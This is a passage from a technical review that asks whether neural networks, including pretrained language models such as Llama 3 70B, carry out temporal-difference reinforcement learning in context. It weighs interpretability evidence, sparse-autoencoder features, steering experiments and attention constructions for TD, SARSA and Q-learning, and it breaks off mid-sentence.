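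Fang and Rajan's network has only three layers. If it could also cover just one connection per layer after the first, the query position could retrieve only two steps of a path that may have six. The network may therefore have had to store partial results before the query arrived. Their six-layer version had similar attribution scores, but because of the baseline problem, those scores cannot show whether the extra layers let it plan at the query.

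The Sokoban network studied by Bush and colleagues learned to plan during model-free training. It is recurrent and sees the whole board at every step, so it does not have to learn the rules of each level from a log. Linear probes showed that, for each square, it represents the direction in which it will later push a box. The network builds these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revises routes that turn out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues also steered its behaviour by changing the represented plan.

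*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of a similar network and found 59 channels (parts of the activations with one number for each square) that represent future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that don't represent future moves.

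Taufeeque and colleagues also found weights that extend a planned route from one square to the next, which they describe as part of a learned transition model. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 helped the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained on 10×10 levels. When they edited the channels for box movements to represent a different move, the network made that move in 86 per cent of cases. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

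A similar edit would strongly test the tagging strategy in Fang and Rajan's tree mazes. For a stored transition at a node away from the path, an experimenter could replace the part of the activations that marks it as off the path with the corresponding part from a tagged transition. If the network relies on tags, it should then move from that node to a child instead of the parent, while its choices at other nodes stay the same. If it computes the path only after the query arrives, the edit should have little effect.

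## Evidence from inside a pretrained language model

Fang and Rajan trained their networks on the tasks they studied, but the language model Llama 3 70B (2024) learned mainly from ordinary text. Any reinforcement-learning variable inside it is therefore probably a by-product of predicting words. Demircan and colleagues searched for such variables in a paper first published in October 2024, and added further controls and two more models in the final 2025 version.

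### Splitting an activation into features

A single number in one of Llama's 8,192-number vectors rarely corresponds to one concept, because networks tend to spread a concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites such a vector as the sum of a few parts. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b) and then ĥ = Df + c,

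where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are the features, and each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + …)².

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second penalises active features, so most stay at zero for any given token.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and task. In the reward tasks, each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which at most a few dozen varied. The training did not use TD errors or values. They then ran a Q-learner on the same log and looked for the features that correlated best with its variables. They acknowledge that autoencoders trained on one task are unsuitable for finding the same variables in others.

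### The fruit game

Demircan and colleagues used negative log-likelihood to measure how well three learners predicted Llama's choices in 100 runs of the fruit game. A lower score means the learner gave those choices a higher probability.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Myopic learner (Q-learning with γ = 0) | 2,864 |
| Repetition of past actions | 5,745 |

The repetition model did worse than chance. It was a weak baseline, because a model with an adjustable weight on past actions would at least have matched chance by setting that weight to zero.

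The gap between Q-learning and the myopic learner is reliable (t = −3.40, p = 0.001) but small. It averages 1.35 per run, and the t-value implies a standard deviation of about 4, so the myopic learner probably fitted better in a sizeable minority of runs. The first move always gives a reward of 0, so the myopic learner has no preference at the start. Q-learning's advantage must therefore come from Llama's first choices. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices Llama made after the seven random episodes of each run, Q-learning typically gave Llama's first choices a probability of about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the myopic learner.

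Monte Carlo and a planner would also produce a preference at the start, but it would develop at a different speed. Suppose a player goes left at the start and then right at the apple several times, earning 9 points each time, and all estimates are initially zero. The table gives the estimated value of going left at the start, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 as in the fitted Q-learner.

| Successful episodes so far | One-pass TD | Monte Carlo or certainty equivalence |
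|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.91 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 8.91 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 8.91 |

A large β could compensate for TD's small values, but TD's preference for left would still grow eightfold between the second success and the fifth. Llama's recorded choices could show whether its preference grows this way. Gradual growth would be evidence against simple certainty equivalence, though a Bayesian planner with an uncertain prior would show it too.

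A feature in layer 34 correlated with the TD error at 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variance. The correlation is too strong to be a chance result of searching many features, since the autoencoder was trained on 18,000 activations. But the feature also jumped when rewards or transitions changed halfway through a run, as a general surprise signal would.

Much of the TD error is not specific to TD in this game. When an episode ends, the error is r − Q(s,a), and a Monte Carlo learner or a planner that checks its reward estimate has an error of the same form. TD has an error of its own only on arrival at a fruit:

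γ max Q(fruit,a′) − Q(start,a).

Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the last four transitions because this setting fitted Llama's behaviour and activations well, but averaging mixes the two kinds of error. Correlating the feature with the unaveraged error on arrivals alone would be a more specific test.

Setting the feature to zero made Llama score worse and play less like a Q-learner, but the edit also replaced the rest of the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which loses whatever the autoencoder did not capture. That loss is unlikely to explain the poorer fit to Q-learning, because removing the feature in the same layer with the lowest correlation with the TD error did not have that effect. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, avoids the problem by adding the reconstruction error back, so that the edit changes only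 the chosen feature. The choice of control feature is a weaker point, because a feature with a very low correlation may matter little to the task. A better control would be a feature that is equally active but correlates with surprise or reward instead of the TD error.

Setting the feature to zero may also be the wrong way to remove the TD error, because TD errors can be negative and ReLU features can't. If the feature is moderately active when the error is zero, switching it off amounts to inserting a large negative error. If it responds only to positive errors, switching it off removes those and leaves negative errors unchanged. The model should make different mistakes in these two cases, but an overall drop in returns can't distinguish them.

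Demircan and colleagues also scaled the feature by −10, which weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and TD errors. This suggests that later layers depend on the feature. But the edit produces an activity level that the autoencoder could never assign, and they report no equally strong edit to a control feature, so general damage to the activations could have caused part of the effect.

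### Predicting another learner on a grid

In the grid task, Llama read the moves of 50 Q-learning agents and predicted each next move, rather than choosing moves itself. The agents walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5×5 grid, losing 1 point for each step and gaining 1 at the goal.

Llama's predictions improved over 320 steps. Besides the control with random rewards, Demircan and colleagues ran the task without rewards. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring but made later predictions worse. Reversing the sign of every reward had a smaller effect, which fits poorly with the TD account. With reversed signs, every ordinary step gives a reward of 1 and reaching the goal gives −1, so a learner that computed values from those rewards would expect the agents to avoid the goal. The small effect suggests that Llama predicted most moves from the agents'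 earlier moves.

In most layers, the best features correlated more strongly with the agents' own Q-values and TD errors than with those of a myopic learner or of a Q-learner trained on random rewards. Four features from layer 40 onwards correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher. Setting all four to zero made Llama's predictions much worse, while removing the least correlated features from the same layers barely changed them.

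These correlations are higher than in the fruit game, but they are weaker evidence about how Llama itself learns from rewards. A Q-learner produced the moves, so a network that predicts them well needs something resembling a Q-learner's values. A planner could model a Q-learner this way and still plan its own decisions.

One reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, that Llama might copy the actions from the episode with the highest reward. Demircan and colleagues tested this with a model they call Look-up. It predicted Llama's choices in the fruit game less well than Q-learning did, but on the 5×5 grid its predictions were very similar to Llama's. They therefore used a 7×7 grid with a random starting position in each episode. Look-up stayed near chance there, while Llama continued to improve. Llama also predicted well in states that it had seen only in the middle of earlier routes, where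 Look-up guesses at random.

They interpret this as evidence that Llama is doing TD learning. It is good evidence that Llama isn't copying whole episodes. But a Monte Carlo learner that records the return from every state along a route would also act correctly there, as would a planner, so the comparison with Look-up cannot support TD over either.

### Learning a graph without rewards

In the third task, Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk on a graph. The graph had 15 nodes in three communities of five, with a few connections between communities, and each node was assigned a random word. After about 100 steps, Llama predicted the next word about as accurately as possible. The maximum was 25 per cent, because every node had four equally likely neighbours, and Llama reached 24.3 per cent.

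Activations in the middle layers also reflected the graph's larger structure. Demircan and colleagues could use them to identify the nodes that connect two communities, although predicting the next word does not require knowing this. They then compared two descriptions of what Llama had learned: a successor representation learned by TD, and a transition matrix obtained by counting moves.

| Variable | Highest correlation with a feature |
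|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition matrix | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise at a move, given the transition matrix | 0.18 |

A different measure of similarity, which compares whole sets of activations instead of single features, gave the same ranking.

This is the only one of the three tasks in which TD had a model-based rival, but the rival was incomplete. A planner can compute a successor representation from its transition matrix T, because

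M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

A match with M is therefore evidence that Llama predicts more than one step ahead, which it could do with or without bootstrapping. A fairer comparison would include M computed from counted transitions, which should differ considerably from M learned by TD in a run this short. With γ = 0.99, each row of the true table sums to 100. With α = 0.05 and about 27 visits to each node, a table that starts at zero and learns by one-pass TD would have rows that sum to only about 1.3.

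Such a table also grows throughout the run, whereas each row of the transition matrix always adds up to 1. A feature that merely rose with position in the prompt could therefore correlate with the TD version but have little relation to the transition matrix. Removing the time trend from both would test for this.

Word recognition could also explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.18. The TD error for the successor representation includes the term 1ₛ, which puts a 1 at the current node. While the table's entries are still small, this 1 is the largest part of the error, so a feature that only recognised the current word would correlate with the error for that node even if no learning took place. The largest entry in the surprise signal is at the next node instead. Correlating the features with 1ₛ alone would show how much of the 0.60 comes from recognising words.

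Demircan and colleagues then switched off the best TD feature, which was in layer 64. Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Guessing among all 15 nodes would give 6.7 per cent, so Llama lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. In the next layer, the communities became less distinct and correlations with the successor representation fell, although features that matched the TD error soon reappeared in later layers. The drop in accuracy shows that the feature contributes to prediction. Demircan and colleagues compared the altered network with the intact one, but they don't report switching off a control feature for this task.

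### Which rivals the three tasks excluded

| Task | Rivals included | Important rivals left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit game | Myopic learner, repetition, Look-up | Monte Carlo, planner, Bayesian learner |
| Grid | Myopic learner, Q-learner with random rewards, Look-up | Monte Carlo, planner, Bayesian learner |
| Community graph | Transition matrix and surprise | Successor representation from counted moves or visits |

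The appendix does not fill these gaps in the reward tasks. The fruit game could not have supported the usual test for planning anyway, because it has no rare transitions.

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, language models from Google and Alibaba. The results on the grid and the graph closely matched Llama's. In the fruit game, Gemma and Qwen learned less well than Llama, and the reinforcement-learning models predicted their choices less accurately. But the features in Gemma and Qwen correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did.

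This replication shows that the correlations are more general, but it also makes them harder to interpret. If a model can have equally good "TD features" and still play worse, the features alone are not enough to produce Llama's improvement. The other models may compute the same variables without using them effectively, or the features may track events in the prompt that any language model represents. Lesions in all three models, with the same controls, would help distinguish these explanations.

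### Values, errors and uncertainty in later studies

The first possibility has some support. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the models crossed a 5×5 grid while seeing only the adjacent cells. The paper defined the value of a move as the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal, based on the map revealed so far and treating unknown cells as free.

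Luo and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,200 maps to predict the values of all four moves. On new maps, the probes often identified the best move when the model chose a worse one.

| Model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% of states | 1.8% or less |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 1.8% or less |

The probes also performed well where an obstacle forced a detour, so they were not just using the straight-line direction to the goal. A similar gap appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the researchers estimated the value of each click from 40 sampled continuations.

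They then tried to make the models use these values by changing activations along the probe's direction, but this had little consistent effect. For the grid, they also compared activations from matched observations in which one cell was either blocked or free, learned how the activations changed with the values of the moves, and added that change. This edit shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers, while random and shuffled edits of the same size did not.

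With this steering, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 100 test maps rose from 14 to 30 per cent, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59 to 68 per cent. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the valid move the probe ranked highest, so the steering may not account for the whole improvement.

The values in the grid come from a map rather than a history of rewards, and Luo and colleagues did not look for TD errors, so their results do not favour TD over planning. They do show that the direction from which a variable is easiest to read can differ from the direction that influences choices. A feature selected for its correlation with the TD error may therefore be a poor place to intervene, and a weak effect from intervening on it would not refute the TD account.

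Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for values and TD errors in models solving mathematics problems. They defined the value at any point as the chance that the model would go on to answer correctly. They trained a probe to predict this value from a layer's activation and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the activation's numbers, which they call "value neurons", gave about the same accuracy as all of them. When they set the top 1 per cent to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell far below the original 75.2 per cent.

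| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing these neurons in layer 2 barely affected two tests of factual recall, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons relate specifically to reward. However, they made this comparison in the layer where removal harmed mathematics least. A mathematical solution is also usually much longer than a factual answer, so a slight disturbance at every word has more chances to cause a mistake. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and note that the neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

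Their "dopamine neurons" predict TD errors, but these errors have a different role than in Q-learning. The researchers generated several completions from the end of each paragraph, used them to estimate the chance of success, and subtracted the estimate for the previous paragraph. The result is positive after a useful step and negative after a mistake. Any system that monitors its progress would have a signal like this. The signal would be evidence for TD learning only if the model also used it to correct its estimate for an earlier state, and solving a single problem does not test that.

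For uncertainty, which matters most to the Bayesian account, the closest evidence comes from a game of exploration. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had four language models play Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. In 500 trials, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 elements on average, people found 42, and OpenAI's o1 found 177. All four models are now old. The researchers defined the uncertainty of an element as

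U = √(log T/(t + 1)),

where T is the number of trials and t is the number of times the player has used the element.

A sparse autoencoder feature in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B correlated with uncertainty (U) at 0.73. Another feature, in layer 72, correlated at 0.55 with "empowerment", a measure of how many further discoveries an element makes possible. Removing the empowerment feature made Llama rely on empowerment even less. Removing the uncertainty feature made most of Llama's moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyze.

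Pan and colleagues suggest that Llama decides before it has processed empowerment. But the uncertainty measure U depends only on two counts, so such an early feature may only respond to how often a word appears in the prompt. The invalid moves also suggest that Llama needs the feature just to follow the game. Neither result shows a posterior, in which uncertainty should depend on the outcomes as well as on how often the player has tried something.

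Some of these difficulties may come from testing one feature at a time. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* groups sparse autoencoder features by the kinds of task that activate them (270 groups in the small model Gemma 2 2B). It finds that changing a group tends to alter the output in line with the function assigned to that group. A similar method could find a TD error that several features share, but it would need the same rival variables as controls.

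### An experiment that swaps rival variables

An experimenter who wants to find out what a feature does, and not only whether it matters, needs prompts in which the accounts require different quantities. The experimenter can then copy one quantity at a time from one prompt to another.

A small change to the fruit game is enough to create such prompts. Suppose each fruit now offers only one payment, and right always leads to an orange worth 6. The log has three parts:

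1. Complete episodes, in which left leads to the apple and the apple pays either 4 or 8.
2. Episodes that begin at the apple, which again pays either 4 or 8.
3. A single move from the start to the apple, after which the game breaks off without a payment.

Llama must then choose between left and right in a new episode. The table gives the value of left, assuming enough episodes for the estimates to settle, a planner that relies on recent payments, γ = 1 and α = 0.1.

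| Apple pays early, then recently | TD error on the last arrival | Monte Carlo | One-pass TD | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, then 8 | +4 | 4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 8, then 4 | −4 | 8 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 8, then 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The planner disagrees with the other two learners in the middle rows, where it chooses left after a rise in payments and right after a fall. The last arrival also isolates the TD error. It brings no reward, and left leads where expected, so a feature that tracks reward or surprise about where left leads should be equally active in all four prompts. The TD error is zero in both the first and last rows, but a feature that tracks the apple's value should differ between them.

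The experimenter would choose candidate features using one set of prompts and make the swaps on another. Each swap would replace a quantity in the record of past episodes, before Llama reaches the new choice, so that the swap does not just copy a finished decision.

| Quantity copied into the prompt | Account under test | Predicted effect on left |
|---|---|---|
| A TD error of +4 on the last arrival, in place of 0 | One-pass TD | Its value rises by 0.4 |
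| A return of 8 for one of five left episodes, in place of 4 | Monte Carlo | Its value rises by 0.8 |
| The orange as the place where left leads, in place of the apple | Planner | Its value becomes 6 |
| A record of 48 payments or failures in place of 3, with the same posterior mean | Posterior sampling | Its average stays the same, but choices become more consistent |

Testing the prediction in the last row requires a version of the game in which left gives a reward of either 1 or 0. An experimenter can turn the other predictions into choice probabilities using a β fitted to unaltered prompts. The TD swap should also work in reverse, with an error of −4 making left less likely by a matching amount, and it should leave the value of right unchanged. A feature that only helps Llama follow the game would probably not satisfy all these predictions.

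Batch TD needs a separate check because it arrives at the same values as the planner. If Llama repeats the update over the log from layer to layer, the error on the last arrival should return to near zero in the later layers, even when the payments have changed. Copying in an error at an earlier layer should still change the value of left, whereas it would not affect a planner that computes values from average payments and recorded moves.

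Another advantage of copied activations is that they occur naturally in the model, unlike a feature scaled by −10. The experimenter should still keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error and compare each swap with an equally large change to an unrelated feature. The swaps should also cover several layers, and whole activations as well as single features, because the best place to read a variable may not be the best place to change it.

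## How far the linear-attention results carry over to large pretrained models

Small linear-attention networks learn weights that run batch TD when researchers train them to predict values, and Llama 3 70B contains features that correlate with TD errors. Together these findings suggest that large pretrained models also run TD in context, but that conclusion depends on five premises:

- Softmax attention, in which each position sees only earlier ones, can do what linear attention did.
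- A network that can evaluate a policy can also improve one.
- The network can work from ordinary text instead of a prepared matrix.
- Next-token prediction leads to the same kind of weights as a TD loss.
- The pretrained model has such weights and uses them.

The evidence is best for the first two premises and weakest for the last two.

### Softmax attention

A softmax head, unlike a linear one, can only compute weighted averages. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie and colleagues prove that such heads can still run a form of TD, which they call weighted softmax TD:

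V(s) ← V(s) + α Σ K(s, sᵢ)δᵢ.

δᵢ is the TD error of recorded transition i, and K(s, sᵢ) is the share of attention that state s gives to that transition, where sᵢ is the transition's starting state. Transitions from states with features similar to those of s get more attention. If each state attends only to its own transitions and α = 1, the update replaces V(s) with the average of r + γV(s′), which is one step of policy evaluation in the estimated model. Softmax divides by the number of visits, which the fixed weights of the linear network could not do.

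The construction uses two heads. Each column of the prompt holds a state's features, the reward received on leaving it, and two spare entries for running estimates. The first head averages the TD errors and adds the result to the state's own value. The second head computes the same average, multiplies it by γ and writes it one column to the left, because the next state of one transition is the current state of the following column. Xie and colleagues show that one head followed by a fixed shift gives the same result. They built this shift into the networks they trained, so the networks did not have to learn which state followed which.

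The proof that the estimates converge requires a share m of more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention weight to fall on that state's own transitions. With γ = 0.9, that is more than 95 per cent. One update leaves a fraction 1 − m of the state's own error, then adds at most 1 − m of the errors at other states and at most γ of the errors at next states. The errors are guaranteed to shrink only if the total, 2(1 − m) + γ, is below 1, which requires m to be above (1 + γ)/2.

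Rarely visited states make this condition harder to meet. If a state accounts for one in nine transitions, its match score with itself has to exceed its scores with other states by about 5. For a state that accounts for one in 1,000, the gap has to be about 9.9. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed improvement at γ = 0.9 is less than 5 per cent per layer, so the bound allows 46 per cent of the initial error to remain after 15 layers.

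The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the eight textbook episodes show. With one-hot features, A gives only 25 per cent of its attention to its own transition, yet repeated updates take both V(A) and V(B) to 0.75. After one layer V(A) is already 0.56, because A attends to B's transitions and receives their rewards directly. It would also be 0.56 if A ended the episode without reaching B. The two cases first differ in the second layer, where V(A) is 0.62 if A leads to B and 0.44 if it does not. An early rise in a state's value is therefore weak evidence of bootstrapping in a softmax network.

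Xie and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on random versions of Boyan's chain. The networks learned weights that add the reward and the discounted next value and subtract the current value, as in a TD error. This pattern began to appear only after attention had become fairly concentrated on matching states.

Their training theorem shows that the TD weights are one global minimum of the loss, but only in the limit as first the context length and then the depth go to infinity. One term in the bound is proportional to L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n, for L layers and n transitions. With γ = 0.9, this is about 1,800/n for three layers and 10¹⁵/n for 15, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a deep network with a prompt of realistic length.

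Softmax networks may also fail to learn an algorithm designed for linear attention. Liang and Lai trained several one-layer networks to copy the updates of SARSA, a TD method for choosing actions. On new tasks, SARSA itself earned an average return of 0.403 and the linear-attention network earned 0.404, but softmax networks with one and two heads earned only 0.110 and 0.136. A softmax head cannot represent the SARSA update exactly, but it is better suited to a different update, weighted softmax TD. Softmax transformers could therefore still run TD in context, but we should expect a different version of it.

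### The effect of a causal mask

The constructions for linear and softmax TD also differ from language models in letting every recorded transition attend to every other, including later ones. Language models such as Llama have a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions.

We can see the effect by adding a causal mask to the linear network of Wang and colleagues without changing its weights. On the eight episodes, the network correctly estimates the value of B as 0.75 after one layer, but its estimate rises to 1.08 after two, although no episode's total reward can exceed 1. With the mask, the network computes each stored transition's error from an incomplete set of rewards, so the errors no longer cancel.

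The mask also makes the order of the episodes matter. If the A episode comes first, the position that stores the move from A to B can't receive information about the later rewards from B, so V(A) stays at 0 however many layers the network has. If the A episode comes last, V(A) starts to rise in the second layer, as it did without the mask.

A causal transformer could still run batch TD with other weights, for instance by collecting the transitions at positions after the log. But a language model cannot simply contain the weights from these two constructions. And if a language model's choices change when episodes are moved within the log, the cause could be the mask's effect on a repeated TD update rather than one-pass TD.

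### From estimating values to choosing actions

Since May 2026, several papers have extended the theory from policy evaluation to policy improvement. They differ in how much of the algorithm the network itself runs.

**SARSA and actor-critic.** SARSA estimates Q-values and uses the next action actually taken in its target. Liang and Lai constructed a linear-attention layer that performs one batch update,

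w ← w + (α/n) Σ [r + γwᵀφ′ − wᵀφ]φ,

where φ describes the current state and action and φ′ the next ones. The prompt contains 20 transitions and the current weights w, and the layer outputs the new w. A program outside the network then uses w to choose actions, collects 20 more transitions and writes the next prompt. What the agent learned earlier therefore survives only in the 36 numbers of w, so the prompt does not accumulate experience in the usual sense.

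The network was trained with the exact SARSA update as its target. After 5,000 random tasks, its weights matched the construction almost perfectly. It then solved a small grid task unlike those in training, taking 4.56 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 4.50 for the best policy and 52.84 for random moves. This is good evidence that it learned the update rather than a set of solutions. The convergence proof, however, applies only when training starts near the correct weights.

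Actor-critic keeps separate parameters for the policy and the value estimates. For this algorithm, the prompt must also contain the score function, which describes how each policy parameter affects the probability of the chosen action. When Liang and Lai supplied only the features of the chosen action, the network's return levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the original algorithm. Calculating the score function requires the features of every available action, and this prompt omitted those of the actions not chosen.

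Unlike SARSA, which evaluates the policy that produced the data, Q-learning can learn a better policy from poor data because its target uses the best next action. Mo and colleagues constructed a two-layer network for Q-learning. The first layer uses softmax attention to compare the possible next actions, and the second uses linear attention to make the update.

The softmax layer replaces the maximum with an average that favours high values, more strongly at a lower temperature τ. If two actions are worth 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.446 at τ = 0.2 and 0.496 at τ = 0.05. A lower temperature brings the network closer to ordinary Q-learning but makes training harder. In the worst case near the solution, the number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so going from 0.2 to 0.05 takes about 1,000 times as many.

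Mo and colleagues trained the network only on the final update, and it learned to compare actions without separate training for that. This is a stronger result than copying a fixed formula in a single layer. But the prompt still supplied w and the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask matched each transition to its own candidate actions. Each model trained on 46.4 million tasks.

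Policy mirror descent changes action probabilities directly. It multiplies each probability by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size and Q is the action's value, then rescales the results to sum to one. With two equally likely actions worth 9 and 6 and η = 0.5, the better action's probability rises to 0.82 after one step and 0.95 after two. Sui, Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *PolicyAttention* that the updated probabilities are the softmax of log π + ηQ, where π is the current probability, so softmax attention can compute them directly. Their construction also works with a causal mask.

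Sui and colleagues then trained a separate four-layer transformer. On average, its action probabilities differed from those of mirror descent by a total of 0.036, and from those of the closest alternative rule by 0.112. They do not claim that training found the weights of their construction.

A close match on one step does not guarantee good behaviour over many. Rounding a probability of 0.001 to zero is a tiny error, but later updates multiply that probability, so it stays at zero. Sui and colleagues therefore fed the trained network's policies into later inputs. After 20 rounds, the remaining loss of all five networks was within 1.5 times that of exact mirror descent. In these tests, however, an outside program with access to the true game updated the Q-values.

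The Q-target training method in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* comes closest to the ordinary idea of in-context policy improvement. The transformer reads a growing history and estimates the Q-value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. No program supplies w or updated Q-values during the task. But bootstrapping appears only in the training loss, and the paper explicitly avoids claiming that each attention layer performs a bootstrapped update.

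| Method | What the researchers constructed | What training produced | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted softmax TD | A step of value estimation in each layer | Similar weights in three-layer networks | The link between successive states |
| SARSA | One update of w | Nearly identical weights | Current w, action choice and new prompts |
| Actor-critic | One update of policy and values | Nearly identical weights | Current parameters, score function, action choice and new prompts |
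| Q-learning | Comparison of next actions, then one update | The predicted pattern of weights | Current w, features of next actions and the mask |
| Policy mirror descent | A policy update and a one-step value update | Similar policy updates, not the same weights | Policy, Q-values and step size; exact value updates in the main tests |
| Q-target training | A transformer that can approximate the values | Good choices from a growing history | Only the choice of the highest value |

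The table shows that we know most about the algorithm in the networks that do only one prepared step, and least in the network that handles the whole history. None of these papers yet identifies a full policy-improvement algorithm in a network that starts with only a record of experience.

### From prepared columns to ordinary text

In most of these constructions, the prompt matrix already separates states, rewards and next states. Zhao and colleagues do less of this preparation. Their network receives one token for each transition, containing the current state, the next state, the reward and a constant, plus one token for each state.

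On the eight textbook episodes, the token for A would first record one visit, one move to B and a total reward of 0, and the token for B would record eight visits and a total reward of 6. The network would divide by the number of visits to get the estimated transition probabilities p̂ and average rewards r̂. It would then compress these statistics and run value updates on them. In one comparison with 2,000 transitions and 24 states, the compressed context took up 2.49 kibibytes, while the format of Wang and colleagues took up 383.

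This is progress towards realistic input, but it also makes TD harder to distinguish from planning. The network estimates a model of the game before it computes values, so we could equally call it model-based. Although Zhao and colleagues call the input raw, each token still identifies its state exactly, and fixed masks direct the information to the right place.

Ordinary text provides none of this. In the fruit game's log, each transition is spread over several tokens, with other words in between. The model has to work out which words name states and which name actions, convert "6" into a quantity, and link each mention of an orange to earlier ones.

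A pretrained transformer could plausibly carry out some of these steps. Induction heads match a word with its earlier occurrences, and Llama's long vectors have room for the intermediate results that the constructions keep in spare rows. Getting all the steps to work together is harder, because if the model links the wrong reward to a state, even a correct TD update will spread the mistake.

Reading the text also uses up layers. As an illustration, if Llama used 20 of its 80 layers to assemble the transitions and 10 more to turn values into a choice, it would have at most 50 left for value updates. So we can't treat the total number of layers as the number of TD steps.

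### From a TD loss to next-token prediction

Every trained network in these constructions was trained on many prompts, each containing only transitions from one task and, in some cases, the algorithm's current parameters. It was trained either to predict values accurately or to reproduce an algorithm's update. For such a network, TD is useful on every training example.

Estimating values helps a language model only when the estimates improve its next-word predictions. They can do so in text about a person or program that learns from rewards, where good value estimates help to predict the learner's next action. Many other passages about rewards require no calculation. A story about a hungry character who chooses the larger meal, for example, is easy to continue without TD.

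The exact loss may matter less than the range of tasks. Wang, Chandra and Zhang found TD weights after training with either bootstrapped targets or full returns. In earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, TD appeared only when both the transitions and the features varied between tasks. Text is varied, so language models may meet this condition. But it is much less clear that text often contains enough repeated transitions and rewards to make an iterative value calculation worthwhile.

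The choice of training target can still affect how well a network performs. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, networks trained on random behaviour in a simple navigation task scored 14.46 with bootstrapped targets and 9.33 with Monte Carlo returns. Without the history in the prompt, the score was 0.38. The history is clearly necessary, but the gap between the two targets is less certain because the reported ranges, about 3 points either way, cover differences between test episodes, not between independently trained networks.

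The closest evidence from models trained on next-token prediction remains the work by Demircan and colleagues on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It shows that these models contain activity related to TD errors, but not that next-token training produces the weights used in the linear-attention constructions.

### Capacity and the dispute over gradient descent

A growing number of proofs show that, with suitable weights, similar transformer architectures can run TD, SARSA, actor-critic, Q-learning and policy mirror descent. They can also store a model of the game. A large transformer could probably represent all of these methods, so we cannot determine which one a pretrained model uses from a proof that suitable weights exist.

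Research on supervised learning has already gone through a similar dispute. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) showed that a linear-attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, on the examples in its prompt. It also found that small networks trained on supervised-learning problems closely matched gradient descent. Liang and Lai now say the question of which algorithms transformers run in supervised learning has a fairly complete answer. That is reasonable for small trained networks, but the question is much less settled for language models.

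Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi raised the main objections in the same year, in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They pointed out that earlier experiments trained networks directly for in-context learning and that the constructed weights had properties real language models lack. In their tests with LLaMA 7B, in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between the two remained an open hypothesis.

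Both objections to the earlier work also apply to in-context TD. The networks that run it were trained on tasks designed for value estimation, and the constructed weights assume a prompt format and an attention pattern that language models do not have. The test of order applies less directly, because a causal mask can make the result depend on order even if the model repeats a TD-like update. An order effect would therefore be evidence against the exact batch construction, but not against every form of TD.

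In *In-Context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2024), Gilad Deutch and colleagues found that untrained models, which cannot learn in context, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones. Studies of TD features should therefore repeat their measurements on a network with random weights. A high correlation there would suggest that the measure reflects the architecture or the prompt.

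The second warning is that steady improvement across layers is not enough to identify TD, so the choice of algorithms to compare it with matters. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu et al., 2024) compared the layers of transformers trained on linear regression with the steps of several algorithms. The predictions improved from layer to layer, as they would under gradient descent, but the rate was much closer to that of a form of Newton's method, which converges far faster.

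### Predictions for a pretrained model

The theory does make predictions that researchers could test in a model such as Llama. If each layer performs one full value update, the estimates after L updates should be

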